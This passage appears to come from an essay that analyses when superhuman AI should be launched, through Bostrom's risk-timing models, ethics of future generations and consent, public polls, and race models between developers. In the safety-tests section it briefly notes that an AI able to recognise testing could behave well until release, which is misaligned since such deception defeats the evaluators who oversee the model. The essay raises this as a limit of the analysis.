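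The next table adds the adjustments one at a time, with safety work removing 10% of the remaining risk each year.

| What the model includes | Wait if risk today is 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Adding a 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Adding a life twice as good after launch | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
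| Adding risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Risk aversion lengthens the waits, but not by much, which may be because the setting assumes fairly little of it. Leaving discounting aside, a person with a γ of 0.26 would accept a 50% chance of immediate death if surviving multiplied their remaining lifespan by 2.6. Someone with 40 years left would be taking that gamble for the chance to live about 100 more years, and many people would surely refuse.

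### Phases of safety progress

Those versions assume that someone could launch the AI today and that safety work proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom drops both assumptions in a more elaborate model. Before the AI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess how far their findings will apply to it. Once it exists, they can study it directly, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to speed up sharply at that point, then slow as the easier problems run out.

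| Phase | Length | Remaining risk removed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1: before the AI exists | 0, 5, 10 or 20 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2a: first work on the finished AI | 0.3 years | 70% |
| 2b: continued fast progress | 1 year | 25% |
| 2c: slower progress | 5 years | 5% or 10% |
| 2d: long-term research | no end | 2% |

If the AI already existed and launching it today carried a 50% risk, phase 2a would bring the risk down to about 35% in under four months, and phase 2b would bring it to about 26% a year later. At the slower of the two rates for phase 2c, the next year would remove only about 1.3 percentage points. With all the adjustments from the previous table, the best pause would be 1.3 years, ending when phase 2b does.

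The best pauses in this model mostly last from a few months to a few years, but these lengths largely follow from Bostrom's assumptions about when safety progress slows down. He reports 56 combinations of risk and schedule, and some pause is worthwhile in 44 of them. In 32 of those 44, the pause ends exactly at an assumed slowdown, after 0.3, 1.3 or 6.3 years. He had no measurements to base these points on, since nobody has yet done safety work on a superintelligence. If the fast phase lasted five years instead of one, many of the best pauses would be much longer. The model gives a good reason to pause while safety work is going quickly, but we can't use it to estimate how long that will be.

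The best length for the pause also depends on how many people die during it. In the example above, if the death rate fell to 1/1,400 before the launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, it would be 14.9 years. Bostrom notes that a treatment for ageing could come from weaker AI or from ordinary medical research, and that even expecting one would be a reason to wait. If people were confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with a lower total risk of dying than they now face over ten years. Any progress that supervised AI makes against ageing therefore weakens the case for launching AI that can't be supervised.

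He also considers the opposite possibility, that AI just short of superintelligence makes the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons. Doubling the death rate shortens the best pauses, though usually not by much.

### Safety tests

In Bostrom's last model, unlike the earlier ones, the people deciding when to launch don't know how large the risk is. They consider it equally likely that the risk when the AI first exists is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the AI fails with a probability equal to the true risk at that moment.

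After each test they update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to the values that made the result likely. Once the first fifth of the risk has been removed, the average of the seven values is 40%. A pass lowers this estimate to about 24%, and a fail raises it to about 64%. One test is therefore quite informative about whether the AI is very dangerous, but it barely helps distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

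The best plan now depends on the test results, so Bostrom computes it by working backwards from the future in steps of about 18 days, comparing launching with waiting at each step. If the AI exists today and later progress is slow, the average wait under this plan is 1.4 years when the true starting risk is 1%, and 8.9 years when it is 99%. The decision-makers never learn the true risk, but repeated passes or fails move their estimate towards it.

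Testing can lengthen or shorten the average wait. With the slower phase 2c, it lengthens the wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. With the faster phase 2c, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the risk slightly, from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are better off in both cases because they stop waiting once a system keeps passing its tests. The gain is under 4% by the model's measure, partly because Bostrom made the tests infrequent and weak.

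All of this assumes that a more dangerous AI is more likely to fail a test. An AI that could recognize when it was being tested and behave well until its release would pass however dangerous it was. The model is therefore least reliable for an AI whose behaviour people cannot judge.

### Reaching the capability fast, then pausing

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should develop the capability quickly, then be ready to pause briefly before full deployment. He reasons that a month of safety work achieves most just after the AI exists, so it makes sense to get there sooner and spend some or all of the time saved on a pause.

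In one of his cases, the AI would normally arrive in ten years, safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then, and a launch today would carry a 50% risk of killing everyone. If nobody can speed up the AI's arrival, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once it exists and launch after 11.3 years, at a risk of about 16%. If developers could have it immediately, the best plan would be to pause for the same 1.3 years and then launch, at a risk of about 26%. Launching ten years earlier thus adds about ten percentage points to the risk but avoids ten years of ordinary deaths.

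Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how many people would die in those ten years. Rushing gives each person a 74% chance of reaching the long life, leaving aside deaths during the pause, which both plans include. Going slowly gives 66% if 2.5% of people die each year, so rushing is better. But at today's death rate, about 7.5% of people would die in ten years, and going slowly would give 78%. If the calculation also includes Bostrom's discounting, quality of life and risk aversion, the two plans are about equal. These comparisons are not in the paper, and they suggest that its case for hurrying is weaker than its case for pausing. The advice to hurry also depends on someone being able to stop once the AI exists, which competition could prevent.

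### The limits Bostrom sets

Bostrom writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". In the models, one person could set the launch date, but in reality nobody controls it and people want different dates. The old and sick would gain most from an early one. Bostrom also lists many ways a real pause could backfire. In a note above the version he posted online, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

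The models also assume that a launch either kills everyone or succeeds, which leaves out the possibility that people survive under an AI they cannot control. Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and infers that people could tolerate a higher chance of misalignment than of extinction. But that depends on what survival would be like, since some lives under such an AI could be worse than death.

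Bostrom's largest omission is future generations, which he deliberately leaves for later work. His models count only the remaining years that people alive today would lose in a catastrophe, even though nobody would be born afterwards. In the discussion below the paper's online version, he added that he would not argue that this person-affecting view is the correct one. He regards it as one part of a more plausible view.

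## What changes when future people, consent and fairness count?

Extinction would also prevent every life that would have come later. In his earlier work, Bostrom gave that loss the most weight and so accepted far longer delays.

### Future generations

The impersonal view counts the lives of all possible future people as well as those of people alive now. In his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom used this view to assess what is lost when technology advances slowly. He supposed that people eventually settle the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ people, 10²³ people could be alive at once. With lifespans of about a century, each century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or about 10¹⁴ fewer for every second.

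His larger estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. A computer powered by a whole star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain may need about 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ minds. All the stars together could support 10³⁸ minds, and each second of delay would then forgo about 10²⁹ lives.

Bostrom concluded from this that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than avoiding delay, even though the argument looks like the most extreme form of the lost-benefits objection. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of some decades loses a tiny fraction of what people could do with them, while extinction loses all of it. If the stars remain usable for a billion years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. The conclusion doesn't depend on counting simulated minds, because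 the number of lives per star multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally.

By contrast, for people alive today who count only their own lifespans, cutting a 20% risk by one percentage point is worth about two years of waiting.

The figure of 10 million years assumes that nothing else destroys civilization in the meantime, so it isn't a recommendation. Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1% chance each year of ending civilization for good, and a safely launched AI would remove them. If the AI's own risk is 20%, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if it cuts that risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. That is still much less than the half a percentage point that people alive today would need. The impersonal view also doesn't support refusing the technology forever, if settling the galaxies requires it.

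The conclusion is similar even if far fewer people will ever live. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), cites another of Bostrom's estimates, that 10¹⁶ people could still live on Earth alone. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean an average loss of 10 billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people alive now count. Häggström is wary of multiplying a tiny probability by a huge number, though this worry has less force here because the risks in this debate are usually several percent or more. He has also come to see future generations as a detour in the argument when AI might kill everyone within years.

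### How much weight people alive today deserve

Some readers on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted his 2026 paper, defended the paper's focus on existing people. One argued that speculation about what might happen in millions of years is no reason to give billions of living people negligible weight. Another denied that the view is selfish, arguing that it is far from obvious that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people suffer. Behind this is a serious philosophical idea that a person who never exists isn't there to be deprived of anything, whereas someone who dies at 30 loses something.

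The most damaging objection accepts that only existing people count. Jan Kulveit, one of the forum's readers, pointed out that existing people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they can understand. In the surgery comparison, Kulveit argued, a social planner decides when to operate without asking what the patient wants.

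Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He replied that concern for one's children favors waiting but concern for one's parents favors hurrying, and that the wish for the world not to end belonged in a different analysis. His point about children and parents is reasonable, but his reason for setting aside the wish for the world not to end isn't convincing. A living person's wish for humanity to survive is as much that person's own as the wish to reach 100, so a theory that gives weight to what existing people want has to include it.

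It is harder to say how strongly people want this. A critic in the same discussion compared the paper's moral view to that of a sociopath, and argued that plans for climate change and nuclear waste show that governments care about people not yet born. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on amenities for people alive now, and may even leave future generations worse off through debt. The critic conceded that governments care less about future people, but said this is very different from being indifferent to human extinction.

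Bostrom defends working out one moral view at a time. He describes the person-affecting view as one possible group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which a person who is unsure about ethics gives each plausible theory some seats. A reader tested a version of the model that gives another group a little influence. In this version, people give up 10% of their life expectancy to wait longer for superhuman AI, for the sake of all future generations.

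That small sacrifice greatly reduces the risk. If the risk today is 50% and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best choice in Bostrom's simplest timing model is to wait 9.4 years and launch at a risk of 19%. Giving up a tenth of the expected years extends the wait to about 19.6 years and lowers the risk to about 6%. These figures come from applying the reader's method to Bostrom's formula. The extra safety takes so little from life expectancy because, near the best date, launching a few years earlier or later changes it only slightly.

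In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a way to deny responsibility by publishing the case for speed first and leaving future generations for later work. He also reads Bostrom's paper as mostly in favor of rushing, which is only partly fair because the paper recommends a pause in most of its later cases. But the paper doesn't warn readers that its opening comparison with surgery depends on a disputed moral view, and a policymaker may remember the comparison and forget the conditions.

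### What wealth and longer lives are worth

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights*, 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk that would justify.

In Jones's first model, each year of running an advanced AI raises everyone's consumption (what they spend on goods and services) by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. At first, the risk from another year of running the AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to their consumption. When it is worth ten times yearly consumption, the cost equals the gain and people should switch the AI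 off.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value, which economists represent with a number γ. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing however rich they are. People should then run the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have taken a 33% chance of extinction. When γ is 2, extra consumption loses value faster and wellbeing has a ceiling. People should then stop after four and a half years, with 57% more consumption and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk were 2% instead of 1%, the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so they should never start.

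Jones's second model replaces the yearly extinction risk with a single risk at launch, and allows for AI to lengthen lives. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth taking, depending on how fast consumption grows with AI and whether AI halves the death rate.

| γ | 10% growth, same death rate | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, same death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
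|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, even infinite consumption would justify only a small risk, because utility has a ceiling that no amount of consumption can exceed. Longer lives would justify a much larger risk, because a lower death rate can directly offset a risk of extinction, however rich a person is. Both change the person's chance of dying. Jones considers values of γ above 1 more plausible for this problem. If he is right, the case for taking large risks depends on medical benefits, many of which supervised AI might provide.

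The value people place on their own lives also justifies large economic sacrifices for safety. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) notes that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per person.

When Jones gives more weight to the future, the effect on acceptable risk depends on whether AI lengthens lives. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, because the future that extinction would destroy counts for more. But if AI halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would also live longer. In a simple example from Jones, the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespans doubles the number alive at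 any time, so someone who counts every life equally would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to achieve it.

This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the two papers compare different things. Jones compares launching the AI with never having its benefits, whereas Bostrom compares an earlier start with a safer one. If a completely safe AI could provide the same benefits ten years later, Jones's formula would justify a risk of only about 5% to avoid the wait, in the same case where it otherwise justifies 91%. The 5% figure is not in his paper, but he notes that it may be best to delay until the risk is lower.

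### Who gains from an early launch

The old and the young have conflicting interests that don't show up in an average across the whole population. In Bostrom's models, anyone who dies before a launch with a 20% risk of catastrophe loses 1,120 expected years. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year, so by waiting a year that person loses about 0.8 expected years and gains one ordinary year. Waiting would be slightly better for that person even if safety work achieved nothing. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying loses 56 expected years by waiting, and should want to wait only if the risk will fall by about four percentage points that year.

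Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain than people with comfortable lives. He finds that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live on average than people in rich countries, though their younger populations narrow the gap. Jones's model also implies that poorer people would accept more risk for higher consumption, since they benefit more from each extra dollar.

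Many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to somebody who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view supports an earlier launch of superhuman AI than his main models do, because the worst off gain most from an earlier launch and the old and sick among them are least able to wait.

His argument depends on the poor receiving the benefits. His models assume that a successful launch gives everybody the long life, which a reader on LessWrong challenged. A catastrophe would reach everyone at once, but treatments might take decades to reach the poorest places, as measles vaccination did. People who died before the treatments reached them would bear the risk and might gain nothing.

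It also depends on who counts as worse off. The old deserve priority if the worse off are those with few years left, but the young do if they are those who have lived the fewest years so far. Bostrom rejects the second view using an example in which a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old have a disease that will kill each of them at 30, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. It seems wrong that the 10-year-old should have a stronger claim just for having lived less so far. Bostrom prefers to compare the total length of people's lives, which gives the two patients equal claims. He expects this measure to favor the old slightly in rich countries, because today's young will probably benefit from decades of medical progress.

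On the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live far beyond it. This view would favor launching superhuman AI considerably later, because centuries of extra life would be worth little, the old would already have had their share of life, and a catastrophe would take away years that the young could otherwise expect.

Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that people still value their lives after 70. But someone can accept that and still think a child has a stronger claim to reach 70 than a 70-year-old has to reach 1,000.

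Using priority for the worse off to argue for speed has another problem. Bostrom decides who is worse off by how people would fare without the AI, but a catastrophe would create the worst-off people, including some two billion children under 15 who would die after very short lives. Anyone who gives priority according to how lives actually turn out has to weigh those deaths especially heavily, and may prefer a later launch than Bostrom's main models recommend.

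### Imposing the risk on everyone

A developer that launches an AI that no one can supervise takes a risk for everyone, unlike a patient who chooses heart surgery for themselves. Häggström compares the developer to a taxi driver who wants to jump a rising bridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver in his story at least asks the passengers. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström objects that the 2026 paper never mentions consent.

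Agreeing to one such risk is also different from agreeing to a series of them. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance of extinction for the sake of continued AI development. If each new model carried a separate 2% risk, the total chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 models.

Delay also imposes deaths on people who didn't choose them, such as cancer patients who haven't agreed to a later cure. Decker adds, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people expose one another to a risk of death whenever they drive to work or pass on the flu, so imposing such a risk can't by itself make an act wrong. That is true, but a driver imposes a tiny risk on each pedestrian and has to follow laws that voters can change. A 5% chance of killing everybody is far larger and so harder to justify, especially when a private company decides to take it.

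Most people also think causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, which is why a surgeon may not kill a healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. A developer that keeps its AI switched off fails to save people from disease, but if it launches the AI and everyone dies, it has caused their deaths, including those of healthy people who had decades left.

A government ban is a harder case because it stops someone else from helping. A person who locks a doctor out of a ward does more than fail to treat the patients. But locking the door would be justified if the treatment had a serious chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, because the patients can accept that risk only for themselves.

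So deaths caused by launching superhuman AI do not count the same as deaths that launching would prevent. But vaccination programmes cause a few deaths to prevent a great many, and most people think they are right. Similarly, if the probability of catastrophe were small enough, the lives saved by launching could outweigh the wrong of imposing the risk.

Even someone who sees no moral difference between causing a death and failing to prevent one should often prefer to wait. With 8.2 billion people alive, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths, more than the 62 million people who die each year from all causes. A year's delay that cuts the risk by one point therefore prevents more expected deaths than it allows, even if the AI would have saved all 62 million. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, a cut of half a point is enough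 to justify the delay.

### Whose consent would be enough

Häggström recognizes that requiring every person's consent would not work. A single refusal would stop any project that affects the whole world, including, presumably, a project to hold AI back. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his later reply to Bostrom, he sets the minimum at a solid majority of the world's population.

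The available polls suggest that AI companies don't have that kind of support in the United States. In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov's *More expect artificial intelligence (AI) to affect economy negatively than positively* (2026) reports that 71% of Democrats, 66% of Republicans and 59% of independents thought AI was advancing too quickly around the start of June.

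In the same YouGov poll, majorities in every age group thought AI was advancing too quickly. Among adults under 45, 28% were content with the pace, compared with 18% of older adults, although Bostrom's analysis suggests that older people have more to gain from speed. Bostrom had warned that stated preferences might not match interests, because people disagree about how dangerous AI is and care about others, such as their grandchildren.

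These polls are evidence of what Americans want, but a majority can be wrong about what is right or safe, and Americans are only about 4% of the world's population. Someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs or electricity bills, and might answer differently if asked to accept a later cure for cancer in return for a lower risk of extinction. Still, the polls make it hard to claim that the public has already agreed to the gamble.

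## If rivals will build it anyway, does holding back achieve anything?

A developer that heeds the polls and stops may only clear the way for a rival that ignores them.

### Pressing both objections at once

Opponents of restraint often raise the lost-benefits and futility objections together, but each weakens the other. If a rival launches an equally good AI eight months later, the world loses only eight months of benefits. If nobody launches for ten years, the loss is much larger, but holding back was not futile, because it allowed ten more years of safety work.

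Part of the case against restraint still holds. If the AI's treatments would prevent half of all deaths and reach everyone, an eight-month delay would lead to about 21 million deaths, and it would achieve nothing in return if nobody used the time to make the AI safer.

A bigger worry is that the rival may be less careful. Suppose the developer that stops would have launched with a 20% chance of catastrophe, and its rival launches eight months later with a 30% chance. With Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years of life after a successful launch, stopping reduces the average person's life expectancy by about 144 years, roughly 140 from the extra risk and only four from the delay. So if a rival is certain to go ahead, it matters much more who builds the AI than when.

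### How likely a joint stop has to be

The rival might stop too, however. Suppose a joint stop would leave a 5% risk of catastrophe, and let *p* be the chance that the careful developer's stop brings it about. If the careful developer stops, the risk is

5% × *p* + 30% × (1 − *p*)

If it goes ahead, the risk is 20%. Stopping is therefore safer when

*p* > (30 − 20) / (30 − 5) = 40%

The result depends heavily on how much safer the careful developer is. If its own risk is 28% rather than 20%, an 8% chance of a joint stop is enough to justify holding back. Nobody can measure these risks well, and a company has obvious reasons to think highly of its own safety work.

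The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk if the developer goes ahead | Risk if it stops alone | Risk after a joint stop | Chance of a joint stop needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 30% | 5% | 40% |
| The developer is less safe than it thinks | 28% | 30% | 5% | 8% |
| The joint stop is less effective | 20% | 30% | 15% | 67% |
| The developer has only an even chance of launching first | 25% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
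| Negotiators have a 20% chance of a joint stop even if it carries on | 17% | 30% | 5% | 52% |
| The rival takes more care without the competition | 20% | 24% | 5% | 21% |
| The rival takes less care without the competition | 20% | 36% | 5% | 52% |

The last two rows cover the careful company's effect on other developers. By competing, it may speed up the whole field, because rivals copy its methods and cut their own testing to keep up. If the rival's risk would fall below 20% once the company left, stopping would be safer even with no chance of a joint stop. But the company may also set standards that others follow, in which case those standards would get worse if it left.

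The table includes only the risk of catastrophe. A developer may also fear what its rival would do with an AI that works, as Amodei does with authoritarian governments. If it values the rival's success only half as much as its own success or a safe outcome after a joint stop, the 40% in the original example rises to 75%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

Whether a rival would also hold back depends on what it could gain by racing alone. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If there is a catastrophe, both get 0. Otherwise, the AI is worth 80 to whoever launches it first and 10 to the other. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so without a catastrophe the AI is worth 45 to each on average. If both hold back, they later share a safer AI worth 50 to each.

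Suppose the risk is 5% if both hold back, 20% if one races and 30% if both race. Each cell shows A's expected payoff, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 47.5, 47.5 | 8, 64 |
| **A races** | 64, 8 | 31.5, 31.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A and B each do better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 31.5 each, when they could have had 47.5 each by holding back. A promise from B to hold back would not help, because it would only make racing safer for A.

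Now raise the risk to 50% if one races and 60% if both do.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 47.5, 47.5 | 5, 40 |
| **A races** | 40, 5 | 18, 18 |

Racing alone is now too dangerous to be worth what the winner gains, so each developer prefers to hold back if the other does. This makes it an assurance game. But A still does better by racing if B races, so A does better by holding back only if it is at least 63% sure that B will hold back too. With these payoffs, the dilemma becomes an assurance game once the risk from racing alone exceeds about 41%.

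A smaller prize for coming first can have an even stronger effect. With the original risks of 20% and 30%, suppose launching first is worth 55 and coming second is worth 45. If B holds back, A gets 47.5 by holding back and 44 by racing. If B races, A gets 36 by holding back and 35 by racing, so holding back is better either way. The futility objection therefore depends on a large prize for coming first as well as on reckless rivals.

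The companies' statements don't show which game they are in. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so". Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. That may be right, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer a joint pause to a joint race. We could tell the two games apart only by seeing what a company did once its rivals had stopped and it had the chance to pull ahead.

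In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former US Treasury official Connor Martin describes the companies' view as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma" in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other won't take advantage. Because the problem he describes is a lack of assurance, it fits the second table better than the first. But he also points to the stock market, which rewards speed. AI shares fell in the week after the companies' leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026, when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This pressure increases the reward for racing and makes the companies' situation more like a prisoner's dilemma.

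### A leader's caution depends on its lead

Developers in a race also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than differences in safety do.

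Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. The paper works out the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the winner's safety level is

*s* = Δ / *e*

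up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. The leader can't take more care than this because the second team would then find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
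|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that doesn't know it is behind, or that a rival is close, has less reason to take risks. Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race.

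In the model, one team's departure can lower the risk for everyone even if no other team leaves. At full enmity, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 80% to 75% if no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, and from 83% to 80% otherwise. This is evidence against the simplest form of the futility objection, but not against the version about careless rivals, because the model's teams all have the same motives and none is more careful by nature. The teams also can't choose not to build the AI, and they can't react when another team stops, so the model doesn't show whether one team stopping would lead others to stop.

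### Why a worse catastrophe might not slow the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) argues that even the prospect of a severe disaster might not stop developers, because a developer that holds back suffers the same disaster when its rival launches.

In his model, two players can each launch an AI worth *V* at a cost of *I*. The AI is safe with probability π, and otherwise it does damage *D* to both players. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are

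launching first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

letting the rival launch: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. The player launches whenever π*V* exceeds *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose the risk of disaster is 30%, launching lowers a player's payoff by 1, and a disaster lowers every player's payoff by 100. A player will launch once the AI is worth more than about 1.4, even though launching has a negative expected payoff until the AI is worth about 44. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the disaster is twice as bad, the upper value rises to 87 and the lower one stays the same, so a worse disaster widens the range in which players launch at an expected loss.

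Fear of a careless rival makes this worse. If a player thinks its own AI is safer, launching first has an extra benefit, the "saviour premium":

*D* × (π_self − π_rival)

With risks of 20% and 30% and a disaster that costs 100, the premium is 10, or ten times the cost of launching. The player would launch an AI it expected to be worth nothing to keep the rival from launching first. The premium grows with *D*, so the player most worried about disaster has the strongest incentive to race. Two players can reason this way at once, each believing it is the safer one, although at least one must be wrong.

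The weak point of the argument is that Tan assumes the rival will launch. The futility objection is thus one of the model's premises, and the model can't be evidence for it. If holding back has a chance *p* of bringing about a joint stop with a 5% risk, the premium in the example becomes

*D* × (0.10 − 0.25*p*)

This is zero at *p* = 40%, as in the earlier calculation. Greater fear of disaster is a reason to race harder if *p* is below 40% and a reason to hold back if it is above. So two developers who are equally afraid of AI can reasonably do opposite things if they disagree about how rivals would respond.

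Tan also compares launching at a given time with letting the rival launch at that same time, although in his own formula AI becomes safer with more research time. If three years of safety research give a 70% chance of a safe AI, the formula gives about 80% after four. A rival that launched a year later and spent that year on safety would have a risk of about 20% instead of 30%, so the two disaster terms would no longer cancel.

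Tan acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result. In their model, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that his model describes a race already under way. That description fits 2026, but companies already in a race can still stop.

Tan predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race either, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. Events since then count slightly against him. Martin names the Hugging Face incident as one reason the call for a slowdown gained so much attention in September, although calling for a slowdown is much easier than slowing down.

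### When one stop leads to another

*Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, models two firms that can each see when the other stops and respond. Each firm advances its technology until it decides to stop for good. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits, and the size of the risk depends on whichever firm is further ahead. Once both have stopped, there is no more risk of disaster, and they keep earning from the technology they have already built.

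A firm decides whether to continue development by comparing the growth in its profits with the risk of disaster. If another month of development would raise its profits by 3% with a 1% risk of disaster, it continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is 5%, it prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. As the technology becomes more dangerous, the firms move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

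If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the monthly risk overtakes the growth in profits. When one firm stops there, it removes the other's reason to continue, because the risk of further development would then outweigh the added profit. Each firm can foresee this, so either can stop first without fear that the other will continue.

The result weakens if a firm's rival is slow to notice that it has stopped, because until then the firm loses ground and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes. With the paper's illustrative numbers, and taking its unit of time as a year, the average delay would have to exceed 15 years. Those numbers assume that racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year. At 45% a year, the threshold is about seven years. A company might hide a large training project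 for months, but hardly for seven years.

Distrust does more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop. If news takes two years on average to arrive and the yearly risk is 63%, both firms always race to disaster when each thinks its rival is less than about 9% likely to be sane. Between 9% and 17%, they may stop together or race forever, depending on what each expects of the other. At 50%, two sane firms have at most about a 4% chance of racing forever.

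These thresholds are low because the assumed danger is extreme. If the yearly risk is 45%, each firm needs to think there is at least a 38% chance that its rival is sane before it will stop. The less dangerous racing is, the more confident a firm must be that its rival is sane. The percentages come from applying the paper's formulas and are not estimates for real companies.

Faster news that a rival has stopped can do harm when trust is low. If each firm puts the chance that its rival is sane at about 8%, the two can stop together as long as the news takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

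The hopeful results depend on some convenient assumptions. Neither firm thinks its own technology is safer, so there is no saviour premium. A firm that stops can never restart, whereas a real company could, and the paper notes that the threat of restarting could either prolong a race or help to end it early. The paper also assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If it continued, a high but steady risk would give firms no reason to stop.

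Even so, the disagreement with Tan is fairly narrow. Raising the risk makes firms stop sooner in *Racing to Ruin* but not in Tan's model, mainly because only the firms in *Racing to Ruin* can respond to a rival's stopping by stopping too. How a real company or government would respond is a factual question that can't be settled by modeling.

### How close the developers are

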